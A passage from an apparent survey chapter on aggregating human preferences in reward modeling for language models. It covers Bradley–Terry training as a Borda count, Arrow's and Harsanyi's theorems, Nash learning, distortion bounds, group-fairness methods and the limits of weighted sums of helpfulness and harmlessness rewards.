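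Splitting the outputs therefore can't replace the missing comparisons. Developers can collect them by asking labelers to judge both qualities on the same responses, as the Safe RLHF project did.

Even then, two qualities may nearly always rise and fall together. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated preferences from a reward weighted 25% on truthfulness and 75% on following instructions. They trained ordinary Bradley–Terry models on these preferences, then tested them on responses where the two qualities were negatively correlated. Accuracy fell from 64.5% when the qualities were uncorrelated in training to 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. Accuracy stayed between 67% and 70% on new examples resembling the training data, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed most of the problem. The correlation between the two qualities in the full UltraFeedback dataset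 is 0.63.

### Training on comparisons and attribute scores together

Scores for individual attributes are harder to collect than simple choices, so models that rely on them often have little data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one network on both. If $f(x,y)$ is the list of features, one head with weights $w_S$ learns from comparisons and another with weights $W_M$ predicts a list of attribute scores $a$, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. Training minimises

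$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top f(x,y_w) - w_S^\top f(x,y_l)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\,\big\|W_M^\top f(x,y) - a\big\|^2$$

The two terms can use different prompts and responses, but both adjust the shared features.

In a 7-billion-parameter model, adding 40,000 comparisons to the training of the attribute head raised its score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 66.0 to 79.9. The comparison head also improved, from 64.2 to 71.0 in a 2-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. Zhang and colleagues also trained the two reward models separately and averaged their scores. This average was worse at picking the best of many responses than the comparison model alone, because the attribute model was weaker.

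These results suggest that sharing a network can help, whereas the small mixed models showed interference. But qualities like correctness and coherence usually go together, so this was an easier test than combining helpfulness with harmlessness.

The method comes with a guarantee that depends on a similar condition. Roughly, the features that distinguish preferred responses must also predict higher attribute scores on average. Zhang and colleagues prove that, once both heads have converged,

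$$\bar r(x,y) \;\ge\; c\, r_S(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

where $r_S$ is the comparison head's score, $\bar r$ is the average of the predicted attribute scores, and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants that are at least zero. A high comparison score therefore rules out a very low average when $c$ is positive and $\varepsilon$ is small. It doesn't protect any single attribute, since predicted scores of 5 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness have the same average as two scores of 2. The bound also concerns the model's own predictions, so it preserves people's preferences only if those predictions are accurate. A second theorem, which states that joint training makes both heads more accurate given enough data, assumes that one optimal set of features serves both. That is the assumption the patching experiment calls into question.

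### Keeping only pairs on which the objectives agree

Another approach is to remove the conflict from the data. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, call a pair reward-consistent if the preferred response scores higher on every objective:

$$r_j(x,y_w) > r_j(x,y_l) \quad \text{for every objective } j$$

In HelpSteer2, 60% of pairs fail this test for helpfulness and harmlessness.

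Their theoretical argument concerns versions of direct preference optimisation that handle two objectives. Each pair pushes the policy towards the preferred response with a strength proportional to

$$\sigma\!\Big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w) + \tfrac{w_2}{w_1}\big[r_2(x,y_w) - r_2(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward implied by the current policy, $r_2$ is the reward for the second objective, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights. Suppose $\hat r$ is equal for both responses and the weights are equal. Without the second objective, the strength is 0.5. If the preferred response is one point better on the second objective, it rises to 0.73, and if it is one point worse, it falls to 0.27. The second objective thus reinforces the push exactly when it agrees with the label. This is a result about one pair at a time, and it doesn't guarantee that training on consistent pairs will improve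 both qualities on new prompts.

Filtering alone preserves harmlessness but limits the gain in helpfulness. Xu and colleagues began with a model trained for harmlessness, which gave harmless responses to 90% of a set of harmful requests and won 36% of helpfulness comparisons against a baseline. Further training on a full helpfulness dataset raised the win rate to 72% but cut the harmless rate to 57%. Training on only the consistent pairs kept the harmless rate at 91% but raised the win rate to just 43%.

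Their full method therefore creates new pairs. It samples eight more responses to each prompt, scores all of them with reward models, discards inconsistent pairs and keeps the remaining pair with the largest gap in weighted reward. When they trained for both objectives at once, the average of the harmless rate and the helpfulness win rate was 86.67%, compared with 63.60% for the original data. AI models judged both harmlessness and helpfulness. The 23.07% average gain they report is the difference between these averages in percentage points. Most of it came from harmlessness, which rose by 40 points while helpfulness rose by 6. A similar method that sampled and scored new responses but skipped the consistency test reached 82.04%, so the test accounts for fewer than five of the 23 points.

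Consistent pairs, which all the reward models rank the same way, can be labeled without weighing the objectives against each other. If the reward models rank the two responses correctly on each objective, and the objectives cover everything people care about, then the label is right whatever positive weights people would choose. For the same reason, the policy can't learn those weights from these pairs.

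In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether siblings should be allowed to marry. A detailed answer scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, a vaguer one scores 0.5 and 0.8, and a flat "no" scores 0.4 and 1.0. The method can learn that the detailed answer beats the vague one. It discards the comparison between the detailed answer and the flat "no" because the two scores conflict, but this is where a developer would most need to know what people prefer. Adding back some mildly inconsistent pairs, so that they made up 20% of the data, raised the win rate from 71% to 74% and lowered the harmless rate from 84% to 75%. The filtered data can't show whether people would welcome that trade-off.

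### Asking people about disagreements

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, use disagreement to decide where to collect more labels. The disagreement here is between a single reward model and the reference policy. They sample several responses to a prompt and give each a conflict score,

$$\left|\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{s_r} - \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\mu_\pi}{s_\pi}\right|$$

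where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation over the sampled responses. A response whose reward is two standard deviations above average and whose log-probability is one below average scores 3. The method selects prompts where the reward model and the policy rank the responses differently and the average conflict score is high. People label these responses, and the developer uses the labels to retrain the reward model before training the policy against it.

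In a safety experiment, where lower scores meant safer responses, training with the original reward model gave an average score of 3.92. Adding labels for randomly chosen responses lowered the average to −0.64, and adding the same number of labels for high-conflict responses lowered it to −2.90. Labelling high-conflict responses also worked better in a helpfulness experiment. However, the labels came from a stronger reward model or GPT-4o, not from people.

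The method preserves preferences only if the reward model and the policy are right wherever they agree, because it leaves those cases unlabelled. Liu and colleagues justify this by assuming a strong reference policy. In one of their examples, the reward model gave a high score to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals, a type of harm that neither model's training had covered. The method caught the mistake because the policy gave the advice a low probability. If the policy had also given it a high probability, nobody would have checked it. The conflict score can also waste labels, because longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities, so a good long answer can look like a conflict.

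A developer with several reward models could apply the same idea to the pairs they rank differently, which the consistency test discards. Overall judgments of those pairs would provide the missing information about how to trade one model's score off against another's.

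## When the people giving feedback disagree

Asking people which response is better overall shows how they trade one quality off against another, but people differ in the trade-offs they make. If a developer pools their comparisons, the training loss treats the disagreement as noise around one shared reward function. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that fitting the reward model then amounts to aggregating preferences, as a voting rule does.

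### The voting rule inside Bradley–Terry training

Suppose five people compare a red, a green and a blue logo design. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Everyone judges every pair. Red beats green by 5 votes to 0, blue beats red by 3 to 2, and blue beats green by 3 to 2. Across all pairs, red gets 7 votes, blue gets 6 and green gets 2.

If we fix green's reward at 0, Bradley–Terry training on these votes gives red a reward of 1.55 and blue 1.24. Red gets the highest reward, although three of the five people put blue first. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, while the true figure is 40%. If the reference policy produces red and blue equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy will favour red over blue by about 21 to 1.

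The rewards come out in the same order as the win counts. Ranking options by their wins against all the others is an old voting rule, the Borda count. In general, the Borda score of a response is

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

where $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $D$ is the distribution from which the developer draws responses for comparison. Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by this score if the developer has unlimited comparisons, each response can receive any reward, and both responses in a pair come independently from $D$. The proof that Halpern and colleagues give is short. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which means that

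$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big] = \text{Borda}(y)$$

The left-hand side is the average win rate the model predicts for $y$. It rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

A response does well under this rule if many people find it acceptable. Two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last, so red is arguably a good compromise. Critics object that the Borda count can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

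The result also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. In the logo example, blue would win if red–blue comparisons were more than twice as common as each of the other two kinds. Near-duplicates can change the winner too. Suppose the developer adds three more versions of the blue logo that people can't tell apart from the first, so votes between them split evenly. Red then has 13 wins and each blue version has 13.5. This matters for language models, which often produce many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so responses with many close neighbors count for less. The developer still has to decide how to measure closeness.

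Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of responses before training and discard the margin. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many of these majority contests they win. Blue wins two, red one and green none, so this seemingly routine data cleaning changes the winner from red to blue.

### Two axioms and Arrow's theorem

The tests of unanimity and majority agreement introduced earlier have simple formal versions. Write $w_{a\succ b}$ for the fraction of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. Pareto optimality requires that

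$$w_{a\succ b} = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; r(a) > r(b)$$

The majority test, called pairwise majority consistency, applies only if some available reward function can produce the majority ranking. It then requires, for every pair, that

$$r(a) > r(b) \iff w_{a\succ b} > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The Borda result explains why Bradley–Terry training with unrestricted rewards satisfies the first axiom. If everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, then $a$ does at least as well as $b$ against every other response and also beats $b$, so its Borda score is higher. The same training violates the second axiom in the logo example, because the majority ranking there is blue, red, green.

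The green logo decides the outcome even though nobody ranks it first. Without it, blue would beat red by 3 votes to 2. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
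- No single person's ranking always decides the result.
- The order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Bradley–Terry training with unrestricted rewards meets the first two conditions and gives up the third.

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that turn people's rankings into a single ranking, so it doesn't rule out every way of combining preferences. If people reported utilities in a common unit, the developer could average them, and the order of red and blue would not depend on green. Harsanyi's theorem supports this approach. Adding the scores of several reward models would work the same way if the scores shared a unit. Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply to a rule that returns probabilities instead of a ranking, or when people's preferences are similar enough in structure. For example, if everyone has an ideal length for an answer and likes answers less the further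 they are from it, majority votes on length never form a cycle.

### Unanimity can fail when rewards depend on features

Real reward models compute scores from features, so they can't always set each response's reward independently. This can break even the unanimity guarantee.

Suppose each response has two features and the reward must be a weighted sum of them. Two thirds of people prefer responses with a higher total, and the other third prefer responses with a lower first feature. There are three responses, with features $a = (2,1)$, $b = (1,1)$ and $c = (0,0)$. The larger group ranks them $a, b, c$ and the smaller group ranks them $c, b, a$, so every pair splits two to one. The best-fitting rewards are evenly spaced, at about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. Weighting the first feature by 0.47 gives exactly these rewards, so the second feature gets no weight.

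We now add a near-copy of each response. The copies of $a$ and $b$ are lower by 0.01 in the first feature, and the copy of $c$ is at $(-0.01, 0.02)$. Everyone prefers this copy to $c$, the larger group because its total is higher by 0.01 and the smaller group because its first feature is lower. But the new responses barely change the fitted reward, which still depends almost entirely on the first feature and therefore ranks the copy below $c$. This mistake adds little to the loss because $c$ and its copy are so similar, so the large, disputed differences among the original responses determine the fit.

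This example follows the construction in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, which proves that the problem extends beyond the Bradley–Terry loss. The result covers any loss that is convex, never falls as the rejected response's lead in reward grows, and is lower at some reward gap than at a tie. For each such loss, there are responses and people for which the linear reward that minimizes the loss violates both axioms. Training on majority votes restores majority consistency, but no rule that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee Pareto optimality when rewards are linear.

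The paper offers a rule that satisfies both axioms. The rule fills a ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the responses that some linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins. A developer could compute this ranking with a series of small linear programs, though the paper presents the rule as a theoretical result and doesn't test it in training.

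*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* shows that a more flexible reward model can still violate Pareto optimality, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. The paper treats each principle in a written set, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a voter, so this failure means that a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another can receive the higher reward. This is serious when training on several objectives, because they are much more likely to agree unanimously than thousands of people are.

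The paper's positive result comes from changing the data instead of the reward model. Pareto optimality holds for linear rewards if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and the two responses are the same distance apart in every pair. The loss must also be convex, never decreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero, and at least two voters must have different preferences. Under these conditions, each voter's loss depends only on the length of the reward's weight vector and its angle to the voter's own. If the reward reversed a unanimous preference, turning its weight vector towards the agreed direction would reduce its angle to every voter's vector and lower every voter's loss, so a reward that reverses a unanimous preference can't minimise the loss.

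Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe this work as showing that reweighting the loss can enforce both axioms, but this work proves less than that. A developer can make the distances equal by rescaling, but the work only suggests reweighting the data to even out the directions. Majority consistency fails even with perfectly even data. The work also questions whether majority consistency is desirable here, since with two groups of voters the reward would have to switch completely from one group's preferences to the other's as their shares crossed 50%.

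### Richer features and majority cycles

Sometimes the majority preferences form no consistent ranking. In an example from Dong and colleagues, two thirds of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two thirds prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two thirds prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. This can happen even if every individual is consistent, for example, when three equal groups hold the rankings $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ y_3$, $y_2 \succ y_3 \succ y_1$, and $y_3 \succ y_1 \succ y_2$. The log-odds around the loop sum to $3\log 2 \approx 2.1$ instead of zero, so no reward function can reproduce the votes.

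Whether a reward model encounters such a cycle depends on its features. If they don't distinguish $y_1$ from $y_3$, the model must give both the same score and predict an even split between them. Dong and colleagues separate these two sources of error. Let $p$ be the true share of votes for each pair, $\tilde p$ the average share among pairs with the same features, and $\hat p$ the share that the reward model predicts. The model's excess loss, compared with a perfect predictor of the votes, is

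$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{lost detail}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\hat p)\big]}_{\text{failure to fit one scale}}$$

Adding features reduces the first term but can increase the second by exposing cycles that the coarser features hid. Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on the two terms that move in opposite directions as the features become richer. In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets (Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench), the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

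Richer features don't make the best possible fit worse, because a model can ignore the extra ones if the part computing the score is flexible enough. In the three-response example, both sets of features lead to equal rewards for all three responses and the same total error. The richer features only move the error from the first term to the second. The intermediate optimum in the experiments therefore probably reflects limited data, imperfect training or limits on the reward function. Beyond some point, a better representation can't reduce the remaining error, because that error comes from requiring a single scale.

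### Choosing a policy without a reward

Nash learning from human feedback avoids the single scale. It fits a model that predicts which of two responses people will prefer, and then looks for a policy that no other policy can beat in a direct vote. For one prompt, define the majority margin as

$$M(y,y') = P(y\succ y') - P(y'\succ y)$$

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses whose average margin against every other distribution is at least zero. One always exists, because the problem is a symmetric game in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

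Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 65% prefer C to A. The maximal lottery chooses A with probability $\tfrac13$, B with probability $\tfrac12$ and C with probability $\tfrac16$. Against A, for instance, the lottery loses by a margin of $0.1$ when it chooses B and wins by $0.3$ when it chooses C, so its expected margin is $-0.1 \times \tfrac12 + 0.3 \times \tfrac16 = 0$. If one response beats every other in a direct vote, the lottery always chooses it.

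Language models have too many possible responses to list, so developers approximate the solution by self-play, training the policy to beat responses from its earlier versions. They can also add a KL penalty for each player, as in ordinary reward training.

Maximal lotteries never choose a response if everyone prefers some other response to it, since moving its probability to the preferred response would produce a lottery that beats the original. Exact duplicates don't affect them either, although near-duplicates can change the result, as Halpern and colleagues note. But they provide no score for ranking responses or for adding to other objectives. They can also ignore a large minority. If 51% of people prefer A to B, the lottery always chooses A, however much the other 49% dislike it.

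### How much average utility can training lose?

Votes don't show how much people care. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much utility the average user could lose as a result. They assume each person assigns every response $y$ a utility $u(y)$ between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, preferring $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y)-u(y')))$. Here $\eta$ measures how reliably people choose what they value more. At $\eta = 5$, a person picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 more than 99% of the time.

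If $\bar U(\pi)$ is the average utility that people get from a policy, the distortion of a training method is

$$\sup_{\text{populations}} \;\frac{\max_{\pi'} \bar U(\pi')}{\bar U(\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that the method produces given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always achieves the highest possible average. A distortion of 3 means that the best policy could be three times better for the average person.

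Some loss is unavoidable if each person gives only one comparison. Suppose $\eta = 5$ and there are many responses. About 20% of people get a utility of 1 from response $a$ and nothing from any other. The other 80% get nothing from $a$ and 0.1 from each of the others. A person in the minority almost always votes for $a$, while a person in the majority votes against it only 62% of the time, because the difference is small. These effects balance out, and every pair splits 50–50. The average utility of $a$ is about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any other response, but nothing in the votes points to $a$. Gölz and colleagues use populations like this to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

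$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

This is about 1.08 when $\eta = 1$, 2.5 when $\eta = 5$ and 5 when $\eta = 10$. It grows because more reliable choices contain less information about how strongly people feel. If people always chose the response they valued more, their choices would contain none. In the classical theory, even the best voting rules then do worse as the number of options grows. For linear utilities, *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) studies bounds that depend on the number of features instead of the number of options, which makes the bounds robust to duplicate options.

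Nash learning achieves $D(\eta)$ exactly, whatever pairs people compare and however close the policy must stay to the reference policy. The benchmark is the best policy allowed to move the same distance. For utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$2\sigma(\eta(u-v)) - 1 \;\le\; 2\eta\Big(\frac{u}{4} - \ell v\Big), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta)-\frac12}{\eta}$$

The left-hand side is one person's expected vote margin, and the right-hand side is linear, so it can be averaged over people. The Nash policy $\pi$ ties or beats every allowed policy, including $\pi^*$, the one with the highest average utility. Its average margin against $\pi^*$ is therefore at least zero, which gives $\tfrac14 \bar U(\pi) \ge \ell\,\bar U(\pi^*)$. The ratio $\bar U(\pi^*)/\bar U(\pi)$ is thus at most $1/(4\ell) = D(\eta)$.

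Training on a Bradley–Terry reward model has weaker guarantees. Without a KL constraint, its distortion is at most $D(\eta)^2$ and, for large $\eta$, at least about $\eta$, which is twice the unavoidable amount. With a KL constraint, it can grow exponentially. For example, suppose that $\eta = 10$ and there are three responses. Nearly everyone gets 0.1 from $a$, nothing from $b$ and 1 from $c$, while one person in 2,500 gets 1 from $b$ and nothing from the others. Almost all comparisons involve $c$, and both $a$ and $b$ nearly always lose to it. But $b$ wins slightly more often than $a$ (about 4.5 times in 10,000, compared with 3.2) because the few people who like it almost always choose it over $c$, so it gets the higher reward. If the reference policy almost never produces $c$ and the constraint keeps it rare, training will choose $b$ over $a$, although the average person gets 250 times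 as much from $a$.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend reward-model training against this result in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They argue that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the reference policy produces. They study a version that clips the rewards to limit how extreme they can be. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. In a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion is proportional to $\eta B$, up to logarithmic factors. If the compared responses come from the reference policy itself, the distortion is proportional to $\eta$, which is the best possible up to a constant.

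The two results are compatible, and together they suggest collecting comparisons of the reference policy's own responses. A developer who does this has little reason to worry about the exponential case. Reusing a dataset of other models' responses gives less protection, although the loss grows only with the logarithm of the mismatch. Nash learning doesn't need the distributions to match. All of these bounds describe the worst population that the assumptions allow, so they don't predict how much a particular policy will lose.

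### Protecting smaller groups

A policy with a high average utility can still serve some people badly. Gölz and colleagues cite an argument by Chakraborty and colleagues that ordinary reward training may follow a majority and ignore a minority. Max-min training addresses this by learning a reward $r_g$ for each group $g$ and choosing the policy that does best for the worst-off group:

$$\max_\pi \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(y)\big]$$

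Suppose one group makes up 70% of users and another makes up 30%. Response X is worth 10 to the larger group and 0 to the smaller one, Y is worth 0 to the larger group and 10 to the smaller one, and Z is worth 6 to both. Maximising the average selects X, with an average of 7. Max-min training selects Z, which gives each group 6.

Because this protection doesn't depend on a group's size, a group of 1% can veto something that greatly benefits everyone else. The method also compares rewards between groups, although learned rewards have no common unit or zero point. If one group's rewards happen to be low, training will favour that group whether or not it is worse off.

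Proportional alignment instead gives each group influence in proportion to its size. In its simplest form, the policy produces each group's favourite response with a probability equal to the group's share of the population. Halpern and colleagues describe a related approach that fits a small set of reward functions whose combined votes reproduce the observed vote shares, trains a policy for each, and samples among the policies. Over many conversations this preserves a variety of views, which could be valuable in creative writing. It is harder to defend for safety, because if 5% of people wanted dangerous instructions, the policy would provide them 5% of the time.

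Each method would give the five people choosing a logo a different result. All the methods respect the unanimous preference for red over green as long as the rewards and policy are unrestricted, but they treat the majority differently. For max-min training, suppose each person's first, second and third choices are worth 2, 1 and 0.

| Method | Logo chosen | What it secures | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
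| Bradley–Terry reward, low $\beta$ | Red | Broad acceptability | Majority consistency; independence from other options |
| Majority vote on each pair, then ranking by contests won | Blue | The majority ranking, if it is consistent | The size of each majority |
| Nash learning | Blue | Any option that wins every direct vote; a principled answer to cycles | A score for each option |
| Max-min training | Red ⅔, blue ⅓ | The best result for the worst-off group | Majority consistency; influence in proportion to size |
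| Proportional alignment | Red 40%, blue 60% | Influence in proportion to size | Majority consistency; the same answer for everyone |

No theorem can choose between these methods, because they embody different ideas of what a fair outcome is.

### Why pooled comparisons hide the groups

Max-min and proportional methods depend on each group's preferences, which pooled comparisons may not reveal. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, although the favourites are A and C in the first and B and C in the second. If each person makes only one comparison and the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group, the data are identical. People with no preferences who choose at random would also produce the same data, and collecting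 more comparisons of this kind wouldn't distinguish the three cases.

For the same reason, single comparisons don't show how strongly people prefer one response to another. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The two have the same average utility and split the vote evenly, so single comparisons can't distinguish them, but a developer who cares about equality would prefer the first.

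Linking two comparisons from the same person can reveal much more. Anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first population above, but prefers C to B in the second. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preference types in models where utilities are linear in known features, under mild further conditions. The developer can then optimise for the average, the worst-off group or any other measure of welfare. Asking people to choose the best of three responses can also help. A developer who discards labeler identities when pooling a dataset therefore loses information that more data can't replace.

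Even one comparison per person can be enough if the developer knows which groups each person belongs to. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) considers an assistant that can see something about its users, such as their settings, and can give different groups different answers. Training a separate policy for each group works only if the groups don't overlap, because someone who is both a beginner and a nurse would have two policies. Training one for every combination of $K$ groups could require up to $2^K$ policies.

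The method maintains a probability distribution over responses for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the distributions for that user's groups to choose a response, then updates them using the user's single comparison. With enough data, every group gets the guarantee $D(\eta)$, measured against the best fixed distribution for that group. The data required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the policy is free to produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

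Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and measured utility with held-out ratings. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, and most of the loss disappeared once the policy could treat groups differently. Rating four coffees is much simpler than open-ended conversation, but the experiment did use real differences in taste.

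The guarantee covers only groups that the developer names in advance and can recognise when the assistant is in use. It also assumes that different people can get different answers. That works for preferences about coffee or writing style, but it doesn't settle what an assistant should do when one user's request affects someone else. Personalisation can also narrow what people read and reinforce their existing beliefs, so some researchers want to limit it.

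## Weighted sums of rewards and objectives left out

Developers who train a single policy on several rewards usually combine them in a weighted sum, whether the rewards stand for groups of people or for qualities such as helpfulness. The economist Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for doing so in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

### Harsanyi's theorem

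The theorem is about lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, lists three assumptions:

- For each person $i$, the ranking of lotteries from worse to better satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. Some utility function $u_i$ then ranks lotteries correctly for that person by its average.
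- The ranking of lotteries from worse to better overall satisfies the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Philosophers call this ex ante Pareto, because it judges lotteries before anyone knows the outcome.

It follows that the overall ranking orders lotteries by the average of a weighted sum:

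$$U = \sum_i w_i\,u_i, \qquad w_i > 0$$

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why with two people and some fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least, so we can set the utility of a coconut at 0 for each of them and the overall utility of two coconuts at 0. In one lottery, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both lotteries, so by ex ante Pareto the lotteries are equally good. Their average utilities must therefore be equal, which means that

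$$U(\text{apple, strawberry}) = U(\text{apple, coconut}) + U(\text{coconut, strawberry})$$

If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, ex ante Pareto also implies that the overall ranking matches Ann's, so $U(\text{apple, coconut})$ is a fixed multiple of Ann's utility for an apple. By the same argument, the overall utility of Bob's strawberry is a fixed multiple of his own utility for it, and these two multiples are the weights.

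This proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur with any outcome for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that without this assumption, a weighted sum still exists, but more than one set of weights may work.

The argument also applies to helpfulness and harmlessness if we replace people with objectives. But each reward must then rank lotteries correctly for its own objective, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't ensure. It fits rewards to how consistently labelers choose one response over another, which may have little to do with the lotteries they would accept.

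### Objections to the theorem

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities may not measure well-being. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 units and another with none have about 3.2. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but the sum of utilities is higher when well-being is shared equally. This is prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off, and it is compatible with all three assumptions. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one, and calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". That reply is less useful to a developer, because reward scores already have a definite meaning in terms of labelers' choices, and whether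 they are the right quantities to add is a practical question.

The economist Peter Diamond raised another objection, about fairness. If two patients need the only dose of a medicine and giving it to either would be equally good, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than choosing one of them outright, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

People who value equality can also reject ex ante Pareto. In the first fruit lottery, Ann and Bob always end up about equally well off, while in the second, one of them always does worse than the other. Someone could reasonably prefer the first lottery for this reason. The proof fails if the two lotteries are not equally good.

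Finally, the theorem shows that weights exist but doesn't determine their values. For people, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality: swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. This puts everyone's well-being on one scale with equal weights. There is no similar reason to treat helpfulness and harmlessness as interchangeable, so the developer has to find their relative weights some other way.

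### Strict priority and minimum floors

Some reasonable goals conflict with the theorem's assumptions. One is the tie-breaking rule discussed earlier, in which helpfulness matters only between equally harmless options. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) represents such a rule with an ordered list of utilities, comparing options on the second utility only if they are equal on the first. It shows that, for tasks with many steps and preferences that don't depend on what has already happened, some policy that depends only on the current state is best from every starting state.

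With finitely many responses, a weighted sum can still give the same winner as strict priority for harmlessness. If unequal harmlessness scores always differ by at least 0.1, and helpfulness scores never differ by more than 10, a harmlessness weight over 100 times the helpfulness weight is enough. But learned scores are almost never equal, so under strict priority helpfulness would hardly ever affect the choice. A developer who asks for strict priority probably wants a minimum standard of harmlessness instead.

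*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that, in general, no single reward function can express the goal of meeting minimum thresholds or maximising the lowest of several average rewards. This is because a random mixture of two policies always earns a weighted average of their rewards. Suppose one policy has average rewards of (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). The lowest reward is 0 for each, but an even mixture has (0.5, 0.5), so its lowest is 0.5. A single reward function that scored the two policies equally would have to give the mixture the same score.

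Thresholds cause a similar problem. Suppose harmlessness must average at least 0.8, and two policies average 0.9 and 0.5. Following the first policy 90% of the time and the second 10% gives an average of 0.86, so the mixture meets the threshold, as the first policy does. But if a single reward function scored the second policy below the first, it would also score any mixture of the two below the first.

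### What a weighted sum can reach

Because policies can randomise, the average reward vectors they can achieve form a convex set, which means the set contains the line segment between any two of its points. The developer can reach any point on a segment by choosing at random between the policies at its two ends. This also works for tasks with many steps, if the developer makes the choice once, at the start. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises some weighted sum of the rewards, by a standard result about convex sets, although some weights may be zero.

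Suppose there are three possible responses to a prompt, with these rewards for two objectives:

| Response | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the first objective has weight $w$, A scores $w$, B scores $1-w$ and C scores 0.4. For any $w$, at least one of A and B scores 0.5 or more, so no weighting chooses C. If only average rewards matter, excluding C loses nothing, because an even mixture of A and B averages 0.5 on each objective, compared with 0.4 for C.

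However, each user receives only one response, so half of them get one that fails completely on the first objective and the other half get one that fails on the second. If users need some of both qualities in the same response, only C works. Objectives that look almost identical can lead to these different outcomes. Maximising the lower of the two *average* rewards leads to the mixture of A and B, while maximising the average of each response's *lower* reward leads to C.

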